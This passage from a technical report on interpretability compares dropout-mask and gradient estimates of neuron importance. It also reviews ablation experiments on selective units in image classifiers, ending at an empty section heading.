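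If a network was trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, ablating up to a tenth of the same units keeps it within its training conditions. A second set of masks at a higher rate can then reveal units that have copies, because it more often removes a unit and its copies together. Training without dropout gives no such range, so the experimenter has to choose a tolerable rate from a plot of loss against the fraction of units ablated.

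## Checking whether the dropout and gradient estimates agree

Hobson's twenty-unit network is useful for comparing the two estimates because Hobson recorded both on the same runs. The network takes the coordinates of a point in a square and classifies the point as inside or outside a circle. One layer of 20 ReLU units feeds two outputs, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. Hobson trained the network with every unit on, froze the weights, and ran it on the same test points under 1,000 random masks at each of three keep probabilities. For each mask, Hobson saved the loss and its derivative with respect to each of the 20 gates, whether open or closed.

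| Keep probability | Average loss | Average slope in a gate | Average logarithm of the loss | Average slope of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.028 | −0.069 | −0.080 | −0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | −0.048 | −0.285 | −0.058 |
| 0.75 | 0.584 | −0.027 | −0.729 | −0.047 |

Raising the keep probability from 0.25 to 0.75 turns on an average of ten more units. The average loss falls by 0.443, or 0.044 for each added unit. The average slope at the midpoint, a keep probability of 0.5, predicts a fall of 0.048 per unit. The two estimates differ by only 7%.

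The match is worse if we split the range in half. As the keep probability rises from 0.25 to 0.5, each added unit lowers the loss by 0.030, and from 0.5 to 0.75 it lowers the loss by 0.059. Units therefore become more useful as more of the others are on. But the average slope shrinks in size over the same range, from 0.069 to 0.027. This happens because slopes are more strongly negative at closed gates, and the share of closed gates falls from three quarters to one quarter. The average weights open and closed gates equally only at 0.5.

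These masks also take the network far from its normal operation. At keep probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5, the masked networks have an average loss above 0.693, which is the loss of a network that gives both answers a probability of one half.

### Why the slopes have opposite signs

Hobson also studied the logarithm of the loss, because its values across masks roughly follow a bell curve. At a keep probability of 0.5, the average slope of the log loss was +0.056 at the gates of units that were on and −0.173 at the gates of units that were off. Slightly strengthening an active unit therefore tends to raise the loss, while turning an inactive unit on slightly tends to lower it.

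Both can be true because the curve bends. The masks switch each unit independently of the others, so the two slopes are averages over the same combinations of other units, and we can treat them as the two ends of one average curve. As the gate opens, the curve goes down steeply, levels off and ends slightly uphill. If the slope changes at a steady rate, the lowest point is at a gate of about 0.76, and the total change from closed to open is the average of the two slopes:

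$$\frac{-0.173 + 0.056}{2} \approx -0.058.$$

The masks give a similar figure. As the keep probability rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the average logarithm falls from −0.080 to −0.729, or 0.065 per added unit.

An estimate based only on the units that are on would have the wrong sign. It would imply that removing an average unit lowers the logarithm by 0.056, when removal raises it by about 0.06. A likely cause is the imbalance that random removal creates. Hobson found that four of the units push every point towards "inside", while the others each cut off part of the square's edge. When half of the units are missing, one kind of push is often already too strong, so strengthening a surviving unit can add to the error.

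In this network, the logits are weighted sums of the gated activations, and the loss is a convex function of the logits. The slope of the loss with respect to any gate therefore never decreases as the gate opens, so a unit's true effect must lie between the gradient estimates taken with its gate closed and fully open. This is not guaranteed in deeper networks.

### How much 1,000 masks can resolve

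So far, the dropout and gradient estimates agree when averaged over all 20 units. One unit's estimate could be far too high and another's far too low without changing the average, so a proper test has to compare the units individually.

A thousand masks are barely enough for that. At a keep probability of 0.5, the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 0.554 across masks. A difference in means for one unit then has a standard error of

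$$\frac{0.554}{\sqrt{1000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.035.$$

An average unit's effect of about 0.06 is less than two standard errors from zero. For the effect to be four standard errors from zero, we would need around 5,000 masks.

Regression would help less than usual here, because interactions cause most of the variation. Hobson found that when a mask gave a low loss, the reverse mask, with every gate flipped, tended to give a low loss too. If the units' effects added up, flipping the mask would reverse its effect on the loss, and the correlation between the two losses would be −1. A positive correlation means that interactions within pairs and other even-sized groups account for more than half of the variance. Regression on the individual gates removes none of this variance from interactions, but subtracting the result for each reverse mask, as in *Kernel Banzhaf*, would cancel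 it.

With only 20 units, one could also run all 1,048,576 masks and calculate every unit's effect exactly. But the results would cover only one tiny network with a single hidden layer, and deeper networks may behave differently.

### When the estimates should agree

Call a unit's importance under random masks its mask score. The gradient at the intact network can differ from it for two reasons: the loss may curve as the unit's gate closes, and the unit may matter more or less when other units are missing. If the loss is a quadratic function of the gates, the relation is exact:

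$$I_i(p) = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_i} + \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial g_i^2} + (1-p)\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}.$$

All derivatives are taken at the intact network. $J_{ij}$ is the interaction between units $i$ and $j$, the extra rise in loss from removing both together. The slope alone is the gradient estimate. Adding the curvature term gives leave-one-out importance, and then adding the interaction term gives the mask score.

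The three-unit network from the start of the report has a quadratic loss, so we can check the formula on it using a keep probability of 0.5.

| Unit | Gradient estimate | Curvature term | Leave-one-out | Interaction term | Mask score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |

The gradient estimate should therefore be close to the mask score when removing the unit changes the score little, units interact weakly, and few units are missing. The interaction term is harder to ignore in large networks because it sums over every other unit. Suppose a unit has a leave-one-out importance of 0.01 and an average interaction of 0.00001 with each of 20,000 others. The interactions add up to 0.2, so ablating 5% of the network adds 0.01 to the unit's mask score, doubling it.

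Taking gradients under random masks, as Hobson did, includes the interactions between units. If the loss is quadratic, the average of the slopes with the unit on and with it off is exactly the unit's effect. Each run takes about three times as much computation, but it produces a slope for every unit instead of a single loss. The method can still fail when the curvature changes between off and on. For the saturated unit with $L = \log(1 + e^{-6g})$, the slope is −3 with the unit off and −0.015 with it on. Their average gives an importance of 1.51, more than twice the true 0.69.

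### Gradient estimates against exact removal

In image classifiers, a gradient estimate taken at the right point in the network can closely match the measured effect of removing a unit. In their 2019 work on the squared Taylor criterion, Molchanov and colleagues zeroed filters one at a time in three networks trained on ImageNet. They used a few thousand images to measure how well several estimates correlated with the squared change in loss. The table gives the rank correlations for gradients taken after batch normalisation.

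| Network | Gradient, within a layer | Gradient, all layers | Size of weights, all layers | 2016 criterion, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.870 | 0.965 | 0.587 | 0.287 |
| VGG11 | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.812 | 0.968 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.849 | 0.932 | 0.300 | 0.472 |

Correlations across all layers can make a score look better than it is at ranking filters within a layer. In VGG11, the 2016 criterion had a correlation of 0.968 across the network but only 0.581 within an average layer. Some layers matter so much more than others that a score can rank the filters well overall without distinguishing much between filters in the same layer. A score can also rank filters almost perfectly without accurately estimating the sizes of their effects. The gradient's rank correlation in VGG11 was 0.999, but its Pearson correlation, which depends on those sizes, was 0.798.

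A good correlation also didn't guarantee good pruning. On a smaller ResNet-18, the curvature estimates from *Optimal Brain Damage* had a rank correlation of 0.901 with exact removal, but pruning with them worked poorly. Molchanov and colleagues had squared the estimates before calculating the correlation, but kept their signs when pruning. Filters with large negative estimates therefore counted as important in the correlation but were pruned first. The rankings also became outdated as pruning removed filters, even when they came from exact removal.

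The gradient did much worse in a small digit classifier that Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, trained ten times from different starting weights. It had three hidden layers of five neurons each, so they could set all 150 neurons to zero one at a time and measure the drop in test accuracy. They compared this damage with standard importance scores, including the average absolute value of activation times gradient, and with a score of their own called vulnerability. For neuron $j$, with activation $X_j$ and the correct digit $Y$, it is

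$$v_j = \frac{I(X_j; Y \mid X_{-j})}{I(X; Y)}.$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and $X_{-j}$ is the activations of all the other neurons in the layer. The numerator is the information neuron $j$ adds about the digit once we know those activations, and the denominator is the information the whole layer gives about the digit.

| Score | Earliest of the three layers | Middle | Latest | All 150 neurons |
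|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Activation times gradient | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Size of incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Size of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 | −0.40 |
| Spread of activation | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The gradient's correlation was weakly positive within each layer but negative when all the layers were pooled, because the typical size of the score differed between layers. In VGG11, by contrast, pooling the layers improved the result.

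Saturation probably explains much of the weakness. The neurons used an S-shaped activation function running from −1 to 1, and most of them were near one end of that range on almost every image. Setting such a neuron to zero is a large change, but a gradient measures the effect of a small change, and the neurons it feeds are often too saturated to respond to one. The comparison also put the gradient at a disadvantage because Gutknecht and colleagues compared an absolute score based on the training loss with a drop in accuracy on test images. Their result is a good reason to check the gradient in a new network, but it doesn't contradict the high correlations in ImageNet classifiers.

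Vulnerability has a limitation too, because it can understate the damage to a frozen network. It measures the minimum information lost when a neuron is removed, even if the later layers are retrained to compensate. In a frozen network, the later weights don't adapt to use the information that the remaining neurons still carry. Gutknecht and colleagues prove that, when the loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, the damage is exactly the lost information plus the increase in the mismatch between the later weights and the information available to them.

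Other networks were trained with one random neuron in a chosen layer silenced on each pass. Removing a neuron from that layer after training lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks. With effects this small, there may be hardly any real ranking of neurons for a gradient to match.

The widest gap in agreement between two similar models comes from robot control. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instruction, for example by swapping "left" and "right", then patched the output of the attention step at different layers and measured the error in the predicted movement. Attribution patching had a correlation of 0.946 with exact activation patching in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5,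 not distinguishable from zero ($p = 0.49$).

Swapping directions caused some of the largest errors in π0.5. At four layers, the gradient estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but the measured effects were between −0.05 and −0.35. Leaving out the swapped directions raised the rank correlation only from 0.097 to 0.251, so the estimates were also poor for other changes. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that non-linear effects accumulate over the later layers, and that the directional changes may cross a threshold. The outputs they patched are much larger than single neurons, so curvature should matter more. But they patched the same kind of output in both models, and the gradient estimates alone would not have shown which model's estimates were wrong.

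Redundancy can cause disagreement even in very small models. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained transformers with 16 attention heads and four MLP layers to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then tested them on longer lists than those used in training. The rank correlation between gradient size and the effect of exact removal averaged 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting, and it was −0.18 in one of the ten sorting models.

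On the sorting task, Ye removed components that had large gradients but little individual importance. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage, but part of that ratio comes from comparing the removal of several components with the average for one. Even so, in one model, removing the components one at a time slightly improved accuracy on average, while removing them together lowered it by 73 points.

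Ye's result is less informative about activation times gradient, because the score was the size of the gradient with respect to each component's weights. That score measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights and doesn't estimate the effect of removing the component. It was also larger in early layers than in late ones, regardless of what the components there contributed.

### Mask scores against gradients

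Kramár and colleagues came closest to comparing the two kinds of estimate directly. They estimated the effects of neurons in Pythia language models with attribution patching and with random masks, which gave each neuron a small chance of receiving its activation from a contrasting prompt. They then patched the neurons one at a time, in order of estimated effect, and counted the total forward passes each method needed to find the neurons with the largest true effects.

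Attribution patching needed far fewer runs than the dropout masks. It did better on a prompt about a city's country, on a pair of unrelated prompts, and on a set of prompts where the next word was "a" or "an". The score was the log-probability of the right word, which is less favourable to gradients than a logit difference. Masks did relatively better over a set of prompts, because each run can use a different prompt and the estimates then average over the set without extra runs.

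However, the comparison defined a neuron's true effect as the effect of patching it alone, which is what the gradient method tries to estimate. Kramár and colleagues show that the mask estimate of this effect is unbiased if neurons don't interact, and that under a simple model of interactions its bias grows in proportion to the fraction of neurons patched. Someone interested in redundancy would want to keep this bias, because it comes from interactions between neurons.

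Shah and colleagues used the opposite target. Their method, COAR, fits a linear regression to the results of random masks, separately for each test example. The score is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. They then drew new masks and checked how well the sum of the components' scores predicted the result. Their main experiments covered three image classifiers:

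| Model | Components | Masks for fitting | Ablated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small photographs | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 10% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 5% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weights | 200,000 | 5% |

For ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and actual results averaged 0.65 with regression and 0.34 with leave-one-out scores. A gradient estimate of leave-one-out, conductance, and a related method called internal influence all did worse than leave-one-out in that test.

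This suggests that at least part of the disagreement comes from removing many filters at once. Leave-one-out scores come from exact removal, so they contain no gradient error, but they still predicted the masks' effects poorly. Each mask removed about 1,100 filters, and adding up their separate effects misses everything that depends on their combination. Correcting the gradient for curvature can't fix that. However, the test favoured COAR, because Shah and colleagues fitted it to the same kind of masks they tested it on.

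The scores carried over to somewhat different masks. In ResNet-18, the correlation was 0.74 with 10% of the filters removed, the fraction used for fitting, and fell to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. When Shah and colleagues fitted scores for ResNet-50 at 5% and again at 10%, each set predicted best near the fraction used to fit it. Mask scores for different fractions are slightly different quantities, as the interaction term implies.

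They repeated the exercise on two language models. They divided GPT-2 into 64,512 parts and fitted scores to 200,000 masks that each removed 2.5% of the parts. The correlation was 0.83 with 5% removed, 0.85 with 2.5% and 0.89 with 1%. For Phi-2, a larger model answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, the correlations at the same fractions were 0.58, 0.66 and 0.66. In both models, predictions were at least as good at 1% as at the fraction used for fitting, as expected if interactions matter less near the intact network.

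Using a fifth as many masks lowered the ResNet-18 correlation only from 0.70 to 0.65. Regression still beat leave-one-out with a tenth of the masks in ResNet-18 and a fifth in ResNet-50. For ResNet-50, a fifth of the masks still meant 20,000 runs, close to the 22,720 needed to remove each filter once.

Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose which filters to remove for a particular effect. To reduce ResNet-50's accuracy on chain-link fences, they looked for filters whose scores were much higher on ten images of fences than on other images. Zeroing eight filters cut accuracy on fences from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy unchanged. In another experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on pictures in which a blue square often marked aeroplanes, so that adding the square to other pictures reduced accuracy to 37%. Zeroing 25 filters restored it to 84%, and accuracy on unmarked pictures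 changed by no more than one percentage point. These edits removed far fewer filters than the masks did, so the scores were still useful when most of the network was intact.

### A checking procedure

Since agreement varies so much between networks, anyone using either estimate should test it on the network at hand. A few hundred exact removals are enough for a first check:

1. Fix the score, the data, the replacement value and the ablated fraction, and calculate both estimates for every unit.
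2. Draw 200 units at random, spread over the layers. Separately, list the 50 highest-scoring units under each estimate.
3. Remove each of these units alone and record the exact change in the score.
4. Using only the random sample, calculate the rank correlation of each estimate with exact removal, both within layers and overall.
5. Count how many of the highest-scoring units under one estimate also appear on the other list, and how many have large measured effects.
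6. Repeat the comparison with a random baseline, and with a simple score such as the size of the weights.
7. Draw new masks and check how well the mask scores predict their results.

This takes at most 300 removals, or five hours on Gemma-2-9B at one minute per pass.

The random sample has to stay separate from the top lists. Combining them would add units with unusually large estimates and usually make the correlation look higher than it is across the network. With 200 units, a measured correlation of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.72. If an estimate were unrelated to importance, its measured correlation would still vary around zero with a standard error of about 0.07.

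Rank correlation and overlap can give very different results. Suppose that only ten of 1,000 units matter and the rest differ only by noise. An estimate that ranks those ten first, in the right order, and the others at random would find every important unit, but its rank correlation would be only about 0.03. For overlap, the chance level with lists of 100 units from a network of 10,000 is one shared unit on average.

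When whole sets of units are removed, the baseline should be random sets with the same number of units from each layer. Otherwise, a list that favours a sensitive layer will look better than it is.

A low correlation can also come from noise in the exact measurements. One way to check is to split the examples into two halves, measure the same units on each, and correlate the results. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* reports this check for a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The rank correlation between halves was 0.059 for single neurons, 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100.

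These figures limit how closely any estimate can match the measurements. If the correlation between halves is $r$, the standard formula gives the full set a reliability of $2r/(1+r)$, and even a perfect estimate of the true effects should correlate with the measurements at only about the square root of that reliability. The limit is roughly 0.33 for single neurons and 0.94 for groups of 100. An estimate made from the same examples as the removals can exceed the limit, because both reflect the peculiarities of those examples. In that model, attribution patching had a rank correlation of 0.65 with exact removal of single neurons, which was too low to pass the study's own check. The same examples are best for testing the gradient approximation, and new ones are best for testing whether the ranking generalizes.

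The comparison is also worth repeating on part of the sample with a different replacement value. In Ye's models, switching from mean to zero ablation changed the average correlation from 0.72 to 0.73 for reversing and from 0.27 to 0.34 for sorting. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the two kinds of ablation on groups of neurons in language models, chosen by two gradient-based methods, and found correlations between 0.80 and 0.98 for the drops in accuracy. The choice of value may matter more for single neurons, whose effects are smaller.

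If the gradient disagrees with exact removal, the likely cause is curvature or a badly placed gate. Moving the gate or changing the score to a logit difference is worth trying before corrections that need more compute. If exact removal disagrees with the mask scores, repeating the masks with half the ablated fraction should roughly halve a gap caused by interactions between pairs of units. If the gap changes unpredictably instead, repeating the run with four times as many masks should halve any part of it that comes from random error.

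## What removal experiments showed in image classifiers

Between 2018 and 2021, several groups removed units from image classifiers. Their measurements largely agreed, although their conclusions about single units sounded incompatible. The groups used different scores and data. Some averaged over all the test images, some looked at one class at a time, and some compared units only with others in the same layer.

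### Memorising networks are easier to break

Morcos and colleagues started the debate with experiments on three kinds of network: a digit classifier with two hidden layers, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They trained some copies on the correct labels and others on data with a fraction of the labels shuffled. A network can fit the shuffled labels only by memorising them.

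They then removed units in random order and plotted accuracy against the fraction removed, which gives a cumulative ablation curve. They used training images, because no network can predict shuffled labels on new ones. Every curve started near 100% and ended at chance. The networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner, although more shuffling didn't always mean an earlier loss. Adding random noise to all the units, instead of removing some, gave the same result.

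Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, so a random removal is more likely to hit something in use. They also trained 200 copies of one CIFAR-10 network on correct labels only, varying the starting weights, data order and learning rate. The five that did best on new images relative to their training accuracy withstood removal better than the five that did worst.

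Ablation might also be used to compare networks without a test set. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When Morcos and colleagues repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 settings at random, the setting with the largest area was one of the five best 83% of the time. They cautioned that harder data sets might give different results.

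They described the memorising networks as more reliant on "single directions", meaning single units or fixed combinations of units. But each point on a cumulative curve measures how well a network tolerates losing many units together. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues came closer to measuring dependence on particular units. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. For each of 2,000 training images, they used gradients to find the most important channel (feature map), zeroed it, and repeated this until the network's prediction for that image changed. The search favoured channels whose removal did little harm to predictions on other images.

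On average, it took 5.1 removals to change the answer for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. In both cases, the removed channels were spread over many layers. So memorised answers depend on fewer units, but a network can hold both kinds of answer, and its overall curve mixes them.

Maini and colleagues also trained networks to keep memorised answers in known channels. Some channels stayed on throughout training, while each image had a few others that switched on only when that image was shown. Turning off the image-specific channels after training cut accuracy on the wrong labels from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. A network with ordinary dropout still memorised nearly all the wrong labels.

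### Are selective units more important?

Morcos and colleagues next asked whether the units that respond mainly to one class are the ones a network needs most. They used a selectivity index based on measures from neuroscience. For each unit, they averaged the activation over the test images in each class. If $\mu_{max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{-max}$ is the average over all the other classes, the index is

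$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}.$$

A unit's class selectivity index is 0 if the unit is equally active for every class and 1 if it is active for only one class. A unit whose average activation is 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

One study removed units one at a time and compared the rise in test loss with each unit's selectivity index. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the digit classifier and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective maps did no more harm than removing others. Networks with batch normalisation were more robust to removal than those without it, and their units were less selective.

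The index can be low for a useful unit. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, five of animals and five of vehicles, a unit that outputs 2 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle provides one bit of information about the class, but its index is only 0.38. A unit that responds only to cats has an index of 1 but provides 0.47 bits. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with mutual information in place of the index and found similar results.

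*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) presented this to a general audience as the claim about "cat neurons" mentioned earlier. The original paper was more cautious. It suggested that highly selective units "may" be harmful and that studying them may mislead. It also noted that the experiments had not measured selectivity for features. A wheel detector, for example, is easy to interpret but may respond to several classes of vehicle, so its class selectivity can be modest.

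### A large loss inside a small average

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied a few months later in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They zeroed single units in the image classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-18 and recorded the change in accuracy for each class and overall. Some of the networks were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and others on the 365 scene categories in the Places dataset.

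One AlexNet unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

Both data sets have equal numbers of test images per class, so the overall loss is the average of the class losses. The youth hostel and bedroom classes together contribute (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points, roughly half of the bed unit's overall effect. On ImageNet, losing the correct answers for half the images in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 points. Zhou and colleagues used 50 test images per class, so that is 25 correct answers, and overall accuracy doesn't fall if 25 other classes each gain one. They did find small gains in some classes after most removals.

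Looking only at the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage, however, because one class out of hundreds will do badly by chance. Suppose removing a unit changes 10 of a class's 200 answers at random, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The net change would have a standard deviation of about 3 answers, or 1.6 percentage points, and the worst-hit of 365 classes would typically lose about 5 points even if the unit did nothing useful. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the measured drops, since for more than half the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered some class's accuracy by over 10 points.

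Zhou and colleagues strengthened the case with a control experiment. They applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all the units, then set one coordinate to zero and rotated back. The rotations alone do not change the network's output. Removing a random direction did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a real unit, although both measurements took the maximum over the same classes. The two kinds of removal differed very little in their effect on overall accuracy. Class-specific information was therefore more concentrated in single units than in random mixtures of them.

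Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but when they scored classes separately, they found that it did more damage to the worst-hit class. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights predicted both kinds of damage. A simple classifier given a unit's selectivity for each class identified the worst-hit class 38% of the time in networks it hadn't seen, compared with 0.3% for guessing.

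Removing groups of units had larger effects. Removing the five units with the largest effect on a class's accuracy lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random groups of the same size had almost no effect. Neuron Shapley later found similarly class-specific sets of filters using a different score.

The two groups also used different networks. Most of Zhou and colleagues' detailed results came from an AlexNet without batch normalisation, whereas the convolutional networks in the 2018 selectivity experiments usually had it. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, removing a unit did less damage to the worst-hit class. Adding dropout to the last convolutional layer further reduced the damage from removing units in that layer, but increased the damage from removing units in the layer before it. The size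 of the class-specific effect therefore depends on how the network was built and trained, as well as on the score.

### Ranking within layers

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found another way to change the answer without changing the network. Later layers tend to have more selective units, while removals from early layers tend to do more damage. Pooling all the layers can therefore produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and importance rise together within every layer. Here is an invented example:

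| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 0.3 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 0.8 | 3 |

The rank correlation is +1 within each layer and −0.54 across all six units. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Amjad and colleagues trained fully connected networks on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 copies of each. They ranked neurons by several measures, including mutual information with the class, and removed more and more of them. When they ranked neurons across the whole network, removing those with the least information did more damage than removing random ones. The effect was especially large in digit classifiers trained with dropout, because nearly all the low-scoring neurons were in the first layer and the second layer couldn't work without them.

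Ranking neurons separately within each layer generally reversed the result in networks with ReLU units. Removing the least informative neurons did less damage than removing neurons at random, and removing the most informative did more. The pattern was less clear in networks with S-shaped activation functions or batch normalisation.

Pooling is unlikely to explain all of the original CIFAR-10 result. Morcos and colleagues also looked within layers and found a negative relationship in early layers and none in later ones. Their network was convolutional and used batch normalisation. They also removed units one at a time, while Amjad and colleagues removed them cumulatively because redundancy can hide the effect of a single removal.

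One of the CIFAR-10 networks had many redundant neurons in its fourth hidden layer. About 100 of the most informative of the layer's 500 neurons were enough for full accuracy, yet Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative before the network could no longer classify. In the third layer, only about 70 of 250 neurons seemed to be active. Removing those 70 stopped the network from classifying, while removing all the others had a negligible effect.

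### Twenty units for a ski resort

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a larger network trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they ranked the layer's 512 units by the damage from removing each one alone. They ranked the units on training images and tested the removal of whole groups on new images, so the selection couldn't inflate the result.

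The four most important units for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The single-class score was the network's accuracy at distinguishing images of that class from images of all other classes, balanced so that guessing gives 50%. Overall accuracy required choosing among all 365 classes, where guessing gives 0.27%.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
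|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units, 4% of the layer, were therefore necessary for recognising ski resorts and nearly sufficient, given the rest of the network. The pattern held for the other classes. Removing each class's top 20 units reduced its two-way accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

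The 0.7-point fall in overall accuracy, which Bau and colleagues describe as hardly any change, is too large to come from ski resorts alone. Losing every correct answer in one class of 365 would lower the average by at most 0.27 points, so other classes must have lost accuracy too. This makes sense if many kinds of scene contain snow, trees and houses.

Bau and colleagues measured how interpretable a unit was by checking how well the areas where it was most active overlapped with a labelled object, part, material or colour. The most interpretable units were among the four most important units for many classes, while units that mattered to one class or none were harder to interpret. A tree detector that helps to recognise dozens of scenes is interpretable without being selective for any one class, so this result is consistent with the earlier finding about cat neurons.

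Similar effects appear outside image classification. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that removing 26 neurons associated with both classical music and jazz from a general-purpose audio model improved its accuracy on country and pop. In a test of emotional speech, removing the neurons specific to anger and happiness reduced accuracy on those emotions and changed accuracy on the others only slightly.

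### Training against selectivity

Removing a unit shows what a finished network needs, but a different network might have managed without any such unit. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training objective to

$$\text{loss} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selective units and a positive one rewards them. In a ResNet-18 trained on 200 classes of small photographs, a penalty cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, penalties could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

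The network might have moved the same selectivity into combinations of units, where the penalty wouldn't measure it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these were less selective too. Networks can therefore classify images well with units that are much less selective. Ordinary networks may still use their selective units, since Zhou and colleagues had already measured the damage from removing them.

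In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai, Leavitt, Morcos and colleagues asked why selective units appear if a network can do without them. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and removed units at different stages of training. After training, removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units at random in the early and middle parts of the network, but more damage in the last part. This agrees with the original finding except in the layers closest to the output.

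Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and fell over the next few. Removing selective units did more damage then than it did later, which a removal experiment on a finished network couldn't have detected. Penalising selectivity from the start lowered the network's final accuracy, but starting the penalty after one epoch made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units provide a crude early solution, parts of which survive after the network has found a better one.

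*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) examines individual weights rather than whole neurons. It ranks the weights by size and tests how much accuracy depends on each part of the ranking, partly by removing weights and retraining.

### The tests that Leavitt and Morcos ask for

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that research on single neurons had relied too much on intuition. A striking picture of what excites a neuron encourages people to assume that the picture shows the neuron's usual behaviour, that the neuron handles a distinct part of the task, and that it is typical of the network. Even the first assumption can be wrong, because if a neuron responds to random static, a method that generates its ideal input may produce a plain grey square that looks nothing like the images that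 excite it most.

Removal experiments show how to turn a vague claim into one that evidence could refute. The claim that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network can't be tested, because nobody has said what would count against it. Such neurons can be found, but finding them is little evidence that the network needs them. A better hypothesis is that removing them will lower accuracy.

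In the strongest removal experiments, researchers also predict which images the network will classify less accurately, and by how much. If neurons selective for curves matter individually, removing them should hurt accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. If the network instead represents curves mainly through combinations of neurons, removing a curve-selective combination should do more damage than removing any single neuron.

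Zhou and colleagues had already run part of this test when they measured damage class by class and compared units with random directions. A direction chosen because it responds to curves would be a stronger baseline than a random one. It would also have an advantage over any single unit, because a search over all combinations of units includes each unit on its own. A fair comparison would use images that weren't used to choose either the direction or the unit.

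### Units that barely vary

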